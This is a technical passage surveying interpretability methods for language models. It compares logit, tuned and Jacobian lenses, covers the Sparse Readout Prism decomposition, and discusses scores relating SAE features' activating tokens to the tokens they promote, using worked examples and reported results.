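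Lee and colleagues interpret this as evidence that each layer reads features through its own channel. But the column space of $W_{\ell \to k}$ contains the responses, so it describes what layer $k$ writes. The row space contains the dimensions that the layer reads, and Lee and colleagues did not compare row spaces. In the example, the column space is the line along $(0, -0.5, 2)$, and the row space is the line along $(0, 1, 0)$. Another layer could respond along the same line as the first layer's responses, but to the first dimension instead of the second. The two layers would then have an overlap of 1 on this measure, although they read entirely different features.

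The experiment shows that a layer's responses tend to stay within a characteristic set of dimensions, whichever earlier layer the feature comes from. It doesn't establish that the set is small, because Lee and colleagues fixed the rank at 64 in advance and the matrices left 43 per cent of the held-out responses unexplained. A more direct test of the hypothesis would compare the row spaces of the same 66 matrices. Researchers could then remove the part of a decoder direction that lies outside a layer's supposed channel and check whether the layer still responds the same way.

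## How the choice of lens changes the predicted tokens

Researchers using Query Lens send each feature through the later layers on sampled text. A fitted lens lets them do most of that computation in advance, by estimating one matrix per layer from a corpus. They can then get tokens for any vector at that layer, whether a whole residual-stream state or a single feature's decoder direction, by multiplying it by the matrix and the unembedding. The two best-known fitted lenses often give different tokens for the same vector because researchers fit them to different targets.

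### The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, is an affine map, meaning a matrix $A_\ell$ plus a constant vector $b_\ell$. Barez and colleagues give its logits at layer $\ell$ as

$$y_\ell = U(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell),$$

and its training objective as

$$\min_{A_\ell,\, b_\ell}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\text{KL}\big(p_{\text{final}} \,\|\, \text{softmax}(y_\ell)\big)\right].$$

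The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Training the lens to minimize it brings the lens's output closer to the model's actual next-token prediction, so the lens's list shows which tokens the model is likely to predict at the current position.

The training objective does not require the lens to use the same information as the later layers. Suppose two features always occur together with the same strength $a$, and the later layers respond to only one of them, adding $2a$ to the logit of "tariff". The lens can predict that logit equally well from either feature or a mixture of the two. A researcher who applies the lens only to the feature that the later layers ignore may therefore find "tariff" as the top predicted token, even though removing that feature would not change the model's output.

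Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to measure influence instead. They take the derivative of the last layer's stream at position $t'$ with respect to layer $\ell$'s stream at position $t$, and average it:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompts},\;t,\;t' \ge t}\;\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} .$$

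The average covers every position $t$ in a prompt, the same position and all later ones as $t'$, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. To read a state $h_\ell$, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual last steps, which give each token a probability:

$$p = \text{softmax}\big(U\,\text{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens. A J-lens list shows which tokens a vector makes the model more likely to output, now or later, averaged over many contexts.

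For a feature with decoder direction $d$, the token scores are $U J_\ell d$, up to normalisation. As with the plain projection, the normalisation's divisor does not affect the ranking. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) shows this by writing out the divisor.

Even with the lens fixed, researchers can read a direction in two ways, and *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses both. They can rank all tokens by score, or they can decompose the direction into a few token directions that roughly add up to it. If a direction contains a lot of "tariff" and a little "war", the ranking may list "tariff", "tariffs" and "Tariff" above "war". The decomposition accounts for what the "tariff" variants share only once, so "war" can be one of the few tokens it includes.

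### Final answers and intermediate steps

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues compared the lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. One prompt required the model to identify Mars before answering "red". The J-lens listed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but only fragments such as "vah" below 58 per cent of the model's depth. The tuned lens listed "red" from 38 per cent of the depth onward.

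They then assembled six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, and checked whether each lens ranked that concept near the top at any layer. The J-lens did best on all six, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them. The tuned lens did worst and recovered almost nothing on word associations and poetry. They also compared the lenses' next-token predictions with the model's own. Here the tuned lens was the most accurate at every depth, and the J-lens was less accurate than the logit lens through most of the network.

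They also tested whether the model uses the directions that each lens assigns to the intermediate concepts. On multi-step questions, removing the J-lens direction changed the output distribution about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' directions. This result is stronger evidence for the J-lens than the readability of its lists, but it applies mainly to the middle of the model. In roughly the first third of the layers, J-lens lists are noisy too, and in the last few, all three lenses converge on the next token.

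In that first third, the matrix in the tuned lens was practically the identity. Nearly all of the lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the constant vector $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input. This matters for single features because the constant drops out of a feature's contribution:

$$\big(A_\ell(h + d) + b_\ell\big) - \big(A_\ell h + b_\ell\big) = A_\ell d .$$

If $A_\ell$ is close to the identity, the result is close to the plain projection of $d$. This may help explain why the tuned lens did no better than the plain projection on single features in Lee and colleagues' tests, though they used different models.

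The choice between the logit lens and the tuned lens sometimes matters little for whole states as well. *LatentLens* (2026) compares them on image tokens in four pairings of a language model with an image encoder. The tuned lens raised the share of interpretable readings by 1.8 percentage points in one pairing and lowered it in the other three. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), switching to tuned lenses fitted on yes-or-no questions did not appear to change the results. That check was exploratory and scored only two fixed answer labels, so the lenses could differ in fewer ways than in a ranking of the whole vocabulary.

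A tuned lens cannot correct for everything that later layers do. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out that an attention head's output may support the answer only after a later MLP transforms it. Such a head scores low with both the tuned lens and the plain projection.

### Effects on tokens further ahead

A feature can influence a word that the model writes much later. In one experiment, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it detected. They added the J-lens direction for "lightning" while the model processed the user's message. The model later reported detecting lightning, but it did not write the word earlier in its answer. A list of likely next tokens at the user's message would probably not include "lightning", since the effect appears only when the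 model reaches the point in its answer where it reports what it detected.

Here is an invented example with four positions. The numbers are the changes in each token's logit when a feature is active at the first position:

| Token | Same position | One later | Two later | Three later | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| deal | +2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| war | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0.75 |
| tariff | 0 | +3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

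A lens that covers only the current position ranks "deal" first. The average over all four positions ranks "war" first, although the feature has no effect on "war" at the current position. The largest single effects are on "tariff", but they cancel, so "tariff" scores zero on both lists.

The average also doesn't show when a word will appear. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) notes that the J-lens matrix has no position index. "War" would get the same score of 0.75 if the feature raised it by 3 at one later position and left it unchanged at the others.

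Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tried variants that count only the same position or only later ones. The variants performed fairly similarly on tests of how well they recover intermediate concepts and how much their directions affect the output. But two variants can score alike on those tests and still give different lists of predicted tokens for a particular feature.

Researchers can also choose which positions to include based on the model. For models that process images and text, *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) balances image, text and template tokens as sources and counts only effects on text positions.

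### Which positions dominate the average

The J-lens averages Jacobians over pairs of positions, giving every pair equal weight. A prompt of 128 tokens has 8,256 pairs in which the target is at or after the source, and only 128 of them, or 1.6 per cent, pair a position with itself. The average would therefore mostly reflect effects on later tokens if all the Jacobians were similar in size, but pairs with larger Jacobians contribute more to it.

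Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, measured these differences in Qwen3-8B. They define the energy of a pair as the squared size of its Jacobian:

$$E_\ell(t,t') = \left\lVert \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \right\rVert^2 .$$

A small share of the pairs of positions accounted for most of the energy, which became more concentrated in deeper layers. Many of the strongest pairs linked a position to itself or to a close neighbour, especially in later layers. Others involved a few unusual positions that either influenced many later positions or were influenced by many earlier ones. Yan and colleagues conclude that a J-lens list mainly combines predictions of the next few tokens with concepts from those unusual positions.

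They then rebuilt the lens from selected pairs, using the same 200 texts each time, and tested it on the six kinds of task from the original work. The first measure in the table is the number of consecutive final layers where the lens's top token matches the actual next token. The second is the number of combinations of layer and position where a known intermediate concept is among the top ten tokens.

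| Pairs used | Final layers matching the next token | Places listing the intermediate concept |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.94 | 18.71 |
| Strongest 20% | 1.00 | 22.14 |
| Strongest 1% | 0.98 | 16.45 |
| Same position only | 1.00 | 17.07 |
| All except same position | 0.63 | 15.02 |

Yan and colleagues tried to separate next-token prediction from intermediate concepts by masking the same-position pairs, but this weakened both. A lens built only from same-position pairs listed the concepts in 91 per cent as many places as the full lens did. Much of what the J-lens shows about intermediate steps therefore doesn't depend on averaging over later tokens.

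Filtering for strong pairs raised the average but didn't help on every task. On multi-step questions, the full lens slightly outperformed the version that kept only the strongest 20 per cent of pairs, and the version without same-position pairs did marginally better than both. These results come from one model, and Yan and colleagues describe the work as in progress. A large Jacobian also shows only that a position is sensitive to change, not which tokens would change, so a filter based on energy could discard a weak but consistent effect on one word.

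Yan and colleagues also try to explain why an average of local derivatives should describe a whole state. Let $f(h)$ be the average final-layer state that follows from $h$. If the states $h$ follow a normal distribution, then

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \text{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

The right-hand side is the slope of the least-squares linear fit to $f$. Under this condition, averaging derivatives gives the same matrix as fitting a line to the data.

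Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the states in real transformers are far from normally distributed. As a result, the J-lens can miss the effect of a feature that is either off or strongly on. Suppose the feature's activation is 0 on half of all texts and 10 on the rest, and the later layers add 6 to the logit of "tariff" once the activation passes 5. The derivative is 0 at both values, so the average derivative is 0 too and the J-lens would miss the effect. A line fitted to the data would find it, with a slope of 0.6.

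Yan and colleagues acknowledge this error, along with the error from replacing a curved function with a straight line. In Qwen3-8B, both errors were larger in earlier layers, which may be one reason the J-lens lists from those layers are noisy.

Ostrow and colleagues offer a different account of what the average retains. For a direction $v$ of length 1, they split the size of the lens's response into three factors:

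$$\lVert J v \rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the effect, $\rho_\tau$ is the share that remains after averaging over later positions, and $\rho_c$ is the share that remains after averaging over contexts. A feature for a document's topic can score high on all three if it shifts later predictions in the same direction throughout. A feature that follows the grammar may promote verbs at one position and suppress them at the next, so its effects largely cancel out in the average, as happened with "tariff" in the table of invented effects.

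They propose a family of lenses that recover such changes by weighting the effect $\tau$ positions later by $e^{-i\omega\tau}$. At $\omega = 0$ the effects add up, and at $\omega = \pi$ the weights alternate between −1 and +1. Over the three later positions in the invented example, the alternating weights give "tariff" a score of size 2 and "war" one of size 0.33, whereas the plain average gives them 0 and 1.

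In small transformers trained on artificial sequences, the lenses behaved largely as the theory predicted. The sequences depended on three hidden states. One did not rotate, and the other two rotated by a quarter-turn and a half-turn per token. The ordinary lens ranked the state that did not rotate highest in nearly every training run. The researchers haven't shown that the theory also predicts the rankings of real features in large language models. Their average also begins one token after the source, so it excludes the same-position pairs that were prominent in Qwen3-8B.

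### Sparse Readout Prism

Fitted lenses differ in how they transform a vector before the unembedding, but they all express the result as scores for individual tokens. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) argues that tokens are a poor unit for this readout. "Bug" has one unembedding row for both the insect and the software fault. "London" and its Chinese equivalent, "伦敦", have separate rows even though they name the same city.

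Their method, SRP, splits the unembedding rows into smaller parts. They train a sparse autoencoder on the rows themselves, so each entry in its dictionary is a direction that several tokens may share. These readout features are parts of the unembedding and should not be confused with the features that SAEs find in a model's activations. For token $v$, the unembedding row is

$$u_v = \mu + \sum_i z_{v,i}\,g_i + r_v ,$$

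where $\mu$ is the average row, $g_i$ is the direction of readout feature $i$, $z_{v,i}$ is the amount of it in this row, and $r_v$ is the remainder that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. In the main experiments, each row uses at most 256 readout features.

Any lens ends by passing some vector $x$ to the unembedding. SRP leaves $x$ alone and splits the score. For the difference between the logits of tokens $A$ and $B$, the average row cancels:

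$$x \cdot (u_A - u_B) = \sum_i (z_{A,i} - z_{B,i})\,(x \cdot g_i) + x \cdot (r_A - r_B).$$

Each term in the sum is one readout feature's contribution, which is positive if the feature favours $A$ and negative if it favours $B$. The last term is the residual, which SRP reports so that the parts add up exactly to the score.

Suppose the row for "bug" contains 2 units of a software feature and 2 of an insect feature, and the row for "insect" contains 3 units of the insect feature. In a programming text, the vector $x$ has an inner product of 5 with the software direction and 1 with the insect direction. "Bug" then scores 12 and "insect" scores 3, and the difference of 9 consists of +10 from the software feature and −1 from the insect feature. In a gardening text, the inner products are 0 and 5, so "bug" scores 10 and "insect" scores 15. The two scores for "bug" are similar, but the first comes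 mostly from the software feature and the second entirely from the insect feature.

In a real example, He et al. apply the ordinary logit lens to Qwen3.5-2B on the text "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a". "Bug" scored 20.37 points above "insect". Of this difference, the readout features accounted for +20.43 and the residual for −0.06. The largest contributions came from features associated with software defects.

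Reconstruction is less accurate on average. He and colleagues tested 8,009 logit differences across six models and counted a difference as covered if the reconstruction had the right sign and an error below half the true value. SRP covered 72 to 81 per cent, depending on the model. This was 8.9 to 17.3 percentage points more than the best of six simpler methods, such as reconstructing a row from its nearest neighbours. The median error was 10 per cent.

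Reconstructing the rows accurately doesn't guarantee good predictions either. For one Gemma 4 model outside the six, the reconstructed unembedding captured most of the variation in the rows but gave the same top token as the original on only 33 per cent of states. A researcher using SRP therefore has to check the residual for each score.

He and colleagues tested whether the contributions reflect word senses, using a benchmark of sentences labelled with the intended sense of an ambiguous word. For each sense, they selected the eight readout features whose contributions best distinguished it in training sentences. They then assigned each new sentence to the sense whose eight features contributed most.

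On Qwen3.5-9B, this gave a balanced accuracy of 92.3 per cent, compared with 40.7 per cent with shuffled training labels. With all the contributions, accuracy was 97.0 per cent. A Llama model trained for reasoning reached 79.8 per cent with eight features and 89.2 per cent with all of them.

A simple classifier on the full vector $x$ did slightly better still, at 97.1 and 92.0 per cent, so the information about word senses was already available without SRP. The advantage of SRP is that it assigns this information to named parts of the token's score, whereas a logit combines those parts into one number.

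### One state, two languages

He and colleagues also used SRP to examine how a lens depends on the text used to fit it. They fitted one J-lens on English text and another on Chinese text, then applied both to the same model states. On a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, the English-fitted lens listed "London" first at layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, and the Chinese-fitted lens listed "伦敦" first.

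The table gives results for 80 prompts (90 for English and German), with each lens fitted on 100 texts. It also includes a ridge lens, a linear map related to the tuned lens. The dominant feature is the readout feature with the largest contribution, positive or negative, to the score of a lens's own top token.

| Model and lenses compared | Different top token: earliest layer tested | Different top token: last layer tested | Same dominant feature: earliest layer tested | Same dominant feature: last layer tested |
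|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, English and Chinese J-lenses | 80% | 62% | 26% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, English and German J-lenses | 80% | 29% | 36% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, English J-lens and English ridge lens | 92% | 49% | 9% | 75% |
| Ministral-3-8B, English and Chinese J-lenses (first pair) | 100% | 64% | 44% | 66% |
| Ministral-3-8B, two English J-lenses | 8% | 4% | 96% | 99% |
| Ministral-3-8B, two Chinese J-lenses | 10% | 5% | 84% | 99% |

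New texts in the same language rarely changed the top token, but texts in another language usually did, so the disagreement is not just noise from using only 100 texts. Tripling the number of texts on Qwen barely changed the rate of disagreement, although the lenses settled on different scripts less often. He and colleagues did not report a comparison at the 1,000 prompts that the original J-lens uses, which they estimate would take about 110 GPU-hours per lens.

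Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also varied their corpus, for instance by excluding certain positions, and found no meaningful improvement over their default. But even when the corpus has little effect on how often a lens recovers the right concept, it can still determine which language the concept appears in.

The later layers may explain this. Suppose they turn the idea of London into 2 units of a shared "London" readout feature plus 1 unit of a feature for the language of the text. A lens fitted on English text averages over the English version of this step and gives "London" a score of 3 and "伦敦" a score of 2. A lens fitted on Chinese text reverses the scores. In both cases, the shared feature supplies 2 of the higher-scoring token's 3 points.

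When the English-fitted and Chinese-fitted lenses named different top tokens, they still shared the same dominant feature in 44 per cent of cases on Qwen and 60 to 61 per cent on Ministral. Across all prompts and layers, the two lenses' full sets of feature contributions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.70, compared with less than 0.10 for different concepts in the same kind of task. Lenses fitted on different texts in one language had a similarity of 0.98 to 0.99, so changing the language altered more than the choice of word.

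Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found English tokens in the middle layers while a multilingual model processed a Chinese prompt, and interpreted them as evidence that the intermediate computation takes place in English. The results from He and colleagues weaken this kind of argument by showing that the English tokens may instead reflect the English text used to fit the lens. The model may still work in an English-like form, but the language of the listed tokens is not enough to tell whether it does.

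SRP's dictionary does not depend on the texts used to fit the lenses, but it does depend partly on English text, because it is trained in part to preserve the top token's logit on states sampled from English. Its features also vary between training runs. When He and colleagues took groups of tokens that two dictionaries agreed on, a third dictionary recovered 72 to 75 per cent of those tokens, compared with 43 to 49 per cent for a nearest-neighbour method. Two lenses can therefore share a dominant feature in one dictionary but not in another.

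### When the tokens cause the mismatch

The SRP experiments used whole states, but a fitted lens's matrix can also be applied to a single feature's decoder direction. A feature might be active on "伦敦" and have "London" as its top predicted token under an English-fitted lens. Lee and colleagues' input score counts only exact token matches, so this would be a miss, even though the two words mean nearly the same thing.

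An exact match can be just as misleading. If a feature activates on passages about insects and promotes software terms, "bug" may appear both among its activating tokens and on its output list. The score would count this as agreement, although "bug" means an insect in the first case and a software error in the second.

SRP could help tell these cases apart if researchers applied it to individual features. They would compare the readout features behind the promoted tokens with those in the unembedding rows of the activating tokens. A shared "London" feature would suggest that the mismatch lies in the vocabulary. A feature that activates on "deal" and promotes "war" should still show a difference, because the two words have different meanings.

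## Measuring how far a feature's inputs and outputs agree

Researchers have measured agreement between a feature's inputs and outputs both by whether the feature promotes words that tend to follow the text that activates it and by whether it promotes the activating words themselves. A feature that is active on "Eiffel" and makes the model more likely to write "Tower" can therefore count as a match in a study that uses the first measure and a mismatch in one that uses the second.

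### Keys and the words that follow them

Geva and colleagues made an early measurement of this kind in 2020, testing whether an MLP neuron promotes the word that comes next. Their model had 16 layers of 4,096 neurons and was trained on text from Wikipedia. They took every prefix of each training sentence and recorded how well it matched each neuron's key. Annotators then read the 25 best-matching prefixes for each of 160 keys, ten per layer, and noted any pattern shared by at least three prefixes. They found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average. In layers 1 to 9, the patterns were mostly superficial, such as prefixes ending in "substitutes". In higher layers, more of the patterns were topics, such as television shows.

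For the output side, Geva and colleagues multiplied each value vector by the unembedding and took the highest-scoring word. They counted neuron $i$ as a match if

$$\arg\max_t\,(U v_i)_t = \text{the word that follows the best-matching fragment for } k_i .$$

One key in layer 15, for example, responded to fragments like "owing in large", and the top word of its value was "part". The word "part" followed 92 per cent of the key's 50 best-matching fragments.

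The match rate was close to zero in layers 1 to 10 and then rose to 3.5 per cent, compared with the 0.0004 per cent expected from picking a word at random from the vocabulary. That baseline is too easy to beat because some words are far more common than others. "The" makes up roughly one word in 20 of English text, so if every value had "the" as its top word, the match rate would be about 5 per cent even if keys and values were unrelated. Examples like "part" suggest that some of the matches are real. A fairer baseline would pair each key with the value of a different neuron from the same layer.

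Values that put a high probability on one word matched more often. Geva and colleagues took the 100 values with the highest such probabilities, 97 of which were in layers 11 to 16, and compared each one's top word with 50 fragments instead of one. For 46 of the 100, at least one fragment continued with that word. This is a lenient criterion, and one of their examples, a value whose top word was "jail", met it with only two of the 50 fragments.

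The near-zero rate in the lower layers is hard to interpret. Geva and colleagues suggested that these layers may represent words differently from the upper ones, in which case the unembedding would give the wrong words for them. But a later study of the output side alone, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022), found readable lists at every depth. Annotators looked for patterns in the 30 highest-scoring words of each value. In the same 16-layer model, 55 per cent of the words belonged to a pattern, compared with 23 per cent for random vectors. In GPT-2, the figures were 37 and 16 per cent.

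These lists also show how strict the 2020 test was. One GPT-2 value promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", along with "burgers" and "sushi". If its top word is "drinks" and the text continues with "coffee", the test counts a mismatch, although the value promotes the right kind of word. But GPT-2 has tied embeddings, so some of its readable lists may describe the word the model has just read. The annotators did not look at the keys, so the 2022 results can't show how often this happens. Researchers still use the key-value description, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies it in a comparison with SAEs.

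### Input scores and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) introduced two scores for SAE features in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. Both start from the same list $L$ of the 20 highest-scoring tokens in the projection of the feature's decoder direction.

The input score measures whether the list repeats the tokens that activate the feature. Arad and colleagues take between 20 and 100 sentences that strongly activate it, and pick the most strongly activating token in each. If $T$ is the collection of those tokens, the score is

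$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in L\}|}{|T|} .$$

The output score measures whether amplifying the feature makes the model predict a token from the list. They give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and raise the feature's activation by ten times the highest activation that any feature has on that text. They then find the token in $L$ that ranks highest among the model's predictions. If its rank is $r$, its probability is $p$ and the vocabulary has $V$ tokens, they compute

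$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right) p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{amplified}} - P_{\text{original}} .$$

Two of their examples have nearly opposite scores. The list for a layer-8 feature consists of forms of "primary". Its input score is 0.822, which is what 37 matches in 45 sentences would give, and its output score is 0.000005. The list for a layer-22 feature consists of forms of "hair". Its input score is 0 and its output score is 0.808. "Hair" is an unlikely word after "In my experience,", so $P_{\text{original}}$ is close to zero. If amplification makes it the most likely next token, with a probability of 0.808, then in Gemma 2's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens

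$$S_{\text{out}} \approx \left(1 - \frac{1}{256{,}000}\right) \times 0.808 - 0 \approx 0.808 .$$

The rank makes almost no difference here, since even a token in 1,000th place would have its probability multiplied by 0.996. In practice, the output score is the rise in probability of a single token, so it underrates features that affect many tokens. A feature that raised 20 related tokens to 4 per cent each would give them a combined probability of 80 per cent, but it would score only about 0.04.

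Arad and colleagues sampled 100 SAE features from each layer of Gemma-2 2B and Gemma-2 9B, for totals of 2,600 and 4,200. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, output scores were much higher and input scores were near zero. Both scores were low in the layers between. About 60 per cent of features had an output score below 0.01.

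Arad and colleagues conclude that features in early layers mainly detect patterns in the input, while features in late layers are more likely to drive the output. They suggest that those in middle layers may have intermediate roles that neither score captures.

When they plotted the two scores against each other, most features lay near one of the axes, so a high score on one usually came with a score near zero on the other. A few features scored high on both. The table gives their examples from Gemma-2 2B:

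| Layer | Main word in the list | Word that appeared when they amplified the feature | Input score | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | have | been | 0.911 | 0.126 |
| 13 | enter | into | 0.778 | 0.387 |
| 17 | long | term | 0.867 | 0.354 |
| 18 | contact | lenses | 0.867 | 0.215 |
| 20 | mission | statement | 0.867 | 0.299 |

In each case, the feature is active on one word and promotes another that often follows it. Both words are in the feature's list, with the promoted one usually further down. Arad and colleagues checked this impression using pointwise mutual information, a measure of how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict:

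$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} .$$

They measured the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between the top token in each feature's list and the tokens the model wrote when they amplified the feature. PMI was clearly higher for features with an input score of at least 0.1, whatever their output score. PMI was negative on average for features with a high output score and a low input score. Those features mostly made the model write the top token itself, and a word seldom occurs next to another copy of itself. The check covers only 100 to 200 word pairs per model, because many pairs were missing from the table of word statistics they used.

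### One behaviour, four pairs of scores

Both scores depend on the same list, so two features with the same inputs and effects can get very different scores. The four invented features below are all active on "Eiffel", and amplifying any one of them makes the model write "Tower". They differ only in the tokens that the projection lists.

| Tokens in the list | Input score | Output score |
|---|---|---|
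| "Eiffel" and its variants | high | near 0 |
| "Tower" and its variants | 0 | high |
| both words | high | high |
| unrelated fragments | 0 | near 0 |

A researcher with only the scores would classify these four features as an input feature, an output feature, a hybrid and a feature with no clear role. They could also come from different depths of the same model. An early feature might write the current word's identity into the residual stream, which later layers then use to produce "Tower". A late feature has few layers after it, so its decoder direction has to point to "Tower" more directly. The layer profile that Arad and colleagues found is therefore compatible with features that connect the same inputs to the same outputs at every depth.

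Their "primary" feature behaves like the one in the first row. When they amplified it strongly, the model repeatedly wrote "school", as if continuing from "primary". The feature affected the output, but "school" does not seem to have been among its top 20 tokens, so its output score was almost zero. The "contact" feature behaves much like it, but "lenses" was in its top 20. "Primary" was therefore classed as an input feature and "contact" as a hybrid largely because of which tokens made the list.

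Hybrids are also rare partly because of how they are defined. Projections often list several spellings, inflections and translations of one word, which can fill most of the 20 places. Such a list can match the words that activate a feature or the words that come next, but rarely both, since text seldom repeats a word immediately. A feature can still score high on both measures if it makes its own activating word more likely in a neutral prompt, but the definitions make it hard for a feature that activates on "Eiffel" and promotes "Tower" to qualify as a hybrid.

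Arad and colleagues respond to the objection that the logit lens is unreliable in early layers by arguing that many features have coherent token lists even in layers 0 and 1, and that the high input scores confirm this. For example, the list for one layer-1 feature contains forms of "clear", and the feature is active on "cleared" and "clearing". This shows that the lists are readable, but not that they describe what the features promote. If they describe the current word instead, one would expect an output score near zero.

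This is especially likely in Gemma 2 because its embeddings are tied. In a model with untied embeddings, a feature that records the current word might have a decoder direction that projects to meaningless fragments. Its input score would then fall to zero even though its activating tokens were just as clear. Arad and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only Gemma 2 and only SAEs on the residual stream.

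High scores are much easier to interpret than low ones. A high input score requires real activating examples, and a high output score requires a measured change in the model's prediction. But a feature with an input score of zero may still have a clear input pattern, and one with an output score of zero may still affect the output. This matters less when the scores are used as designed, to choose features for steering a model towards the words in their lists. Discarding features with low output scores does improve steering.

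Researchers need separate evidence about a feature's inputs and outputs to study how the two relate. In their work on Query Lens, Lee and colleagues compare activating tokens with one list and promoted tokens with another. *From Input to Output* uses test prompts for the input side and measured logit changes for the output side. It reports that, of the features with reliable descriptions of both sides, 70.7 per cent have inputs and outputs that differ in meaning.

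### Comparing directions without token lists

Researchers can also compare the two sides of a neuron directly, by calculating the cosine similarity between the direction it detects and the direction it writes:

$$\cos(w_{\text{in}}, w_{\text{out}}) = \frac{w_{\text{in}} \cdot w_{\text{out}}}{\lVert w_{\text{in}} \rVert\,\lVert w_{\text{out}} \rVert} .$$

The "deal" and "war" feature in the three-token example detects the direction $(1, 0, 0)$ and writes $(0, 1, 0)$, so the cosine between them is 0. The cosine would be 1 if the feature wrote $(1, 0, 0)$, adding to what it had detected, and −1 if it wrote $(-1, 0, 0)$, removing it. The calculation doesn't require a vocabulary, corpus or unembedding.

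*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* applies this measure to 12 models, including versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen. Each neuron in these models has two input vectors, $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{in}}$, and its activation is

$$\text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x),$$

where Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU (the Gemma models use a similar function). The researchers sort neurons into six classes according to whether the output vector is similar to, opposite to or unrelated to these two vectors, with a cosine of 0.5 as the cut-off. They call neurons that add more of what they detect enrichment neurons and those that remove it depletion neurons. The output vectors of another class, orthogonal output neurons, are unrelated to both inputs.

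In all 12 models, the median cosine between $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ was positive in the early layers and negative in the last ones. The late-layer result qualifies the view that late units' outputs no longer reflect their inputs. A depletion neuron's input and output weights are closely related, but their cosine is negative. The direction that activates the neuron would appear at the bottom of a projected token list, so an input score based on the top 20 tokens would not capture it. This finding is about neurons, so it doesn't show that Arad and colleagues' late SAE features work the same way.

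The cosine also compares the output with the state of the stream at that layer, which may differ greatly from the words in the prompt. In late layers, the stream may already contain a prediction that the next word is "review". A depletion neuron can detect that prediction and weaken it even if "review" doesn't occur in the prompt.

The measure also can't distinguish a neuron that strengthens a concept from one that retrieves a related fact, because related words often have similar vectors. As the researchers point out, a neuron that detects "Ireland" and writes "Dublin" may have a fairly high cosine and resemble an enrichment neuron.

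For SAE features, a high cosine is even less informative. An SAE is trained to reconstruct its input, which encourages each feature's encoder and decoder directions to be similar. Liu and Deng found an average cosine of about 0.8 on Gemma-2-9B, and about 0.55 in the early layers. The average on Llama-3.1-8B was well below both figures. These values reflect how each SAE represents the stream and don't show whether the model turns the feature's input into a different output.

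### A weight-based account of SAE features

Liu and Deng treat a feature as a pair of directions, an encoder direction $e$ and a decoder direction $d$. They compare each direction with the parts of the model that could supply or use it, which gives four projections:

$$E\,e, \qquad U\,\text{Norm}(d), \qquad W_Q^{(h)}\,\text{Norm}(d), \qquad W_K^{(h)}\,\text{Norm}(d).$$

The first two are the direct encoder and decoder readings, where $E$ is the embedding matrix. The other two use the query and key matrices of attention head $h$ in the next layer, so a feature can have a measurable role even if neither token list makes sense.

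They call a feature semantic if its token list passes three tests. The top ten tokens must have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and the scores of the top 100 must be concentrated on few tokens. For spelling, they use

$$1 - \frac{\text{number of single-character edits}}{\text{length of the longer token}} .$$

"Http" and "https" are one edit apart, so their similarity is $1 - 1/5$, or 0.8. "Tea" and "soda" are three edits apart and score only 0.25. This test favours features for variants of one word. A list of different drinks would probably fail it, even if the theme is obvious.

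To analyse attention, they calculate how much each feature, acting as a query, would attend to every other feature in the dictionary. A feature is a query specialist if, in at least one head, more than 95 per cent of its attention goes to ten features. It is a key hub if, in at least one head, the ten features that attend to it most give it more than 25 per cent of their attention on average. The table gives the share of features in each class, averaged over all layers.

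| Model | Coherent output list | Coherent input list | Query specialist | Key hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.0% | 24.7% | 39.5% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 25.6% | 25.2% | 53.8% | 6.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.8% | 8.9% | 9.8% | 0.9% |

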